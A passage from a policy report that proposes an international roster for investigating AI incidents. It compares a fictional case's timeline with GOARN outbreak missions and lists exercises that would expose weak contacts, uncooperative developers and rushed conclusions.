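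On day 9, the developer sends a written summary. The team should use it but label it as the developer's account, because the team can't check it against records it hasn't seen. On day 14, the report says that the cause remains unproven. The agent stays off, and the office tells other governments that the developer refused access.

Developers may rarely refuse outright once an incident is public. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called OpenAI very constructive and open after the breach came out. Slow, partial cooperation seems more likely, so the office should treat 24 hours without access as a refusal and start on the alternatives, even if the developer is still responding cordially.

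### Hours instead of weeks

The case runs much faster than most GOARN missions, largely because the first responders do not travel. It also assumes that many people have already signed the necessary agreements.

| Step | GOARN's experience | Fictional case | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Eight days after two nurses died in Gulu | 6 hours | An official with authority to ask, who knows the form |
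| First outside help | Within 48 hours of a request during SARS | 20 minutes after the request | Members on call, with contracts and insurance |
| Team and terms | Experts arrived over a week after the alert in Congo in 2018 | 18 hours after the request | Vetted members, employers' permission and standard terms |
| Access to evidence | 23 days from China's request to permission to visit Guangdong | 18 hours after the request | Agreements with the developer and its home state |
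| Work | About 33 days per expert | 13 days | Money for computing and enough test runs |

In the Medicare breach, Services Australia asked OpenAI for details 12 days after the company's email, while in the fictional case the roster's duty officer calls the developer after about six hours. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security centre, according to Information Age, but staff checked the inbox for outside tip-offs once a day. A government may therefore need to change a small routine, such as how often staff check an inbox, more than it needs another team.

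Access must be settled before the mission starts, because a team without it may use up its 14 days asking for records. The states can decide later who pays for flights, and lawyers can argue over the public version of the report while the specialists work.

### Signs of failure and how to find them early

A roster with hundreds of members and a dozen signed agreements can appear ready for years if no one requests help, and still fail on the first day of its first mission. The exercises in the table would test the parts most likely to fail.

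| Sign of failure | Probable cause | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with authority answers within an hour | The contact list is out of date | Call every contact at 3 a.m. on a holiday weekend |
| The developer confirms a request and then goes quiet | Its contact cannot give engineers orders | Run a harmless session on its model, request the records and compare them with the office's own copy |
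| The roster has many members but gets few offers | Managers have not really agreed to release people | Ask without warning who could start tomorrow, and check with their managers |
| The team settles on a cause within hours | Officials want a quick answer | Supply a model with a planted fault and a misleading clue |
| Nobody questions the developer's logs | The team trusts whatever it receives | Delete a few entries from a transcript before handing it over |
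| The ministry waits for the team to decide | The terms do not name a decision-maker | Play the benefits case with the ministry's own staff and a real deadline |
| Other users of the model never get a warning | The host can block it | Have the official playing the host ask the team to keep its finding secret |

The trigger needs its own exercise. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend applying the rules to real incidents to find thresholds that people cannot apply under time pressure. The players should get the facts in the order people learned them, since almost any rule looks good to someone who knows how the incident ended. Two groups should also sort the same incidents separately. If they often disagree, the office should rewrite the questions.

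In the hardest exercise, five states would call the office about the same model on the same morning, and the developer would refuse at hour 20. The office would have to decide which states get the few model specialists, and each state would still have to make its own payment or safety decision by hour 72.

The office could make the night-time calls every three months at almost no cost and run the larger exercises once a year. It should publish how long each developer and government took to answer, because those that answer slowly have little reason to improve if only the office knows their times.
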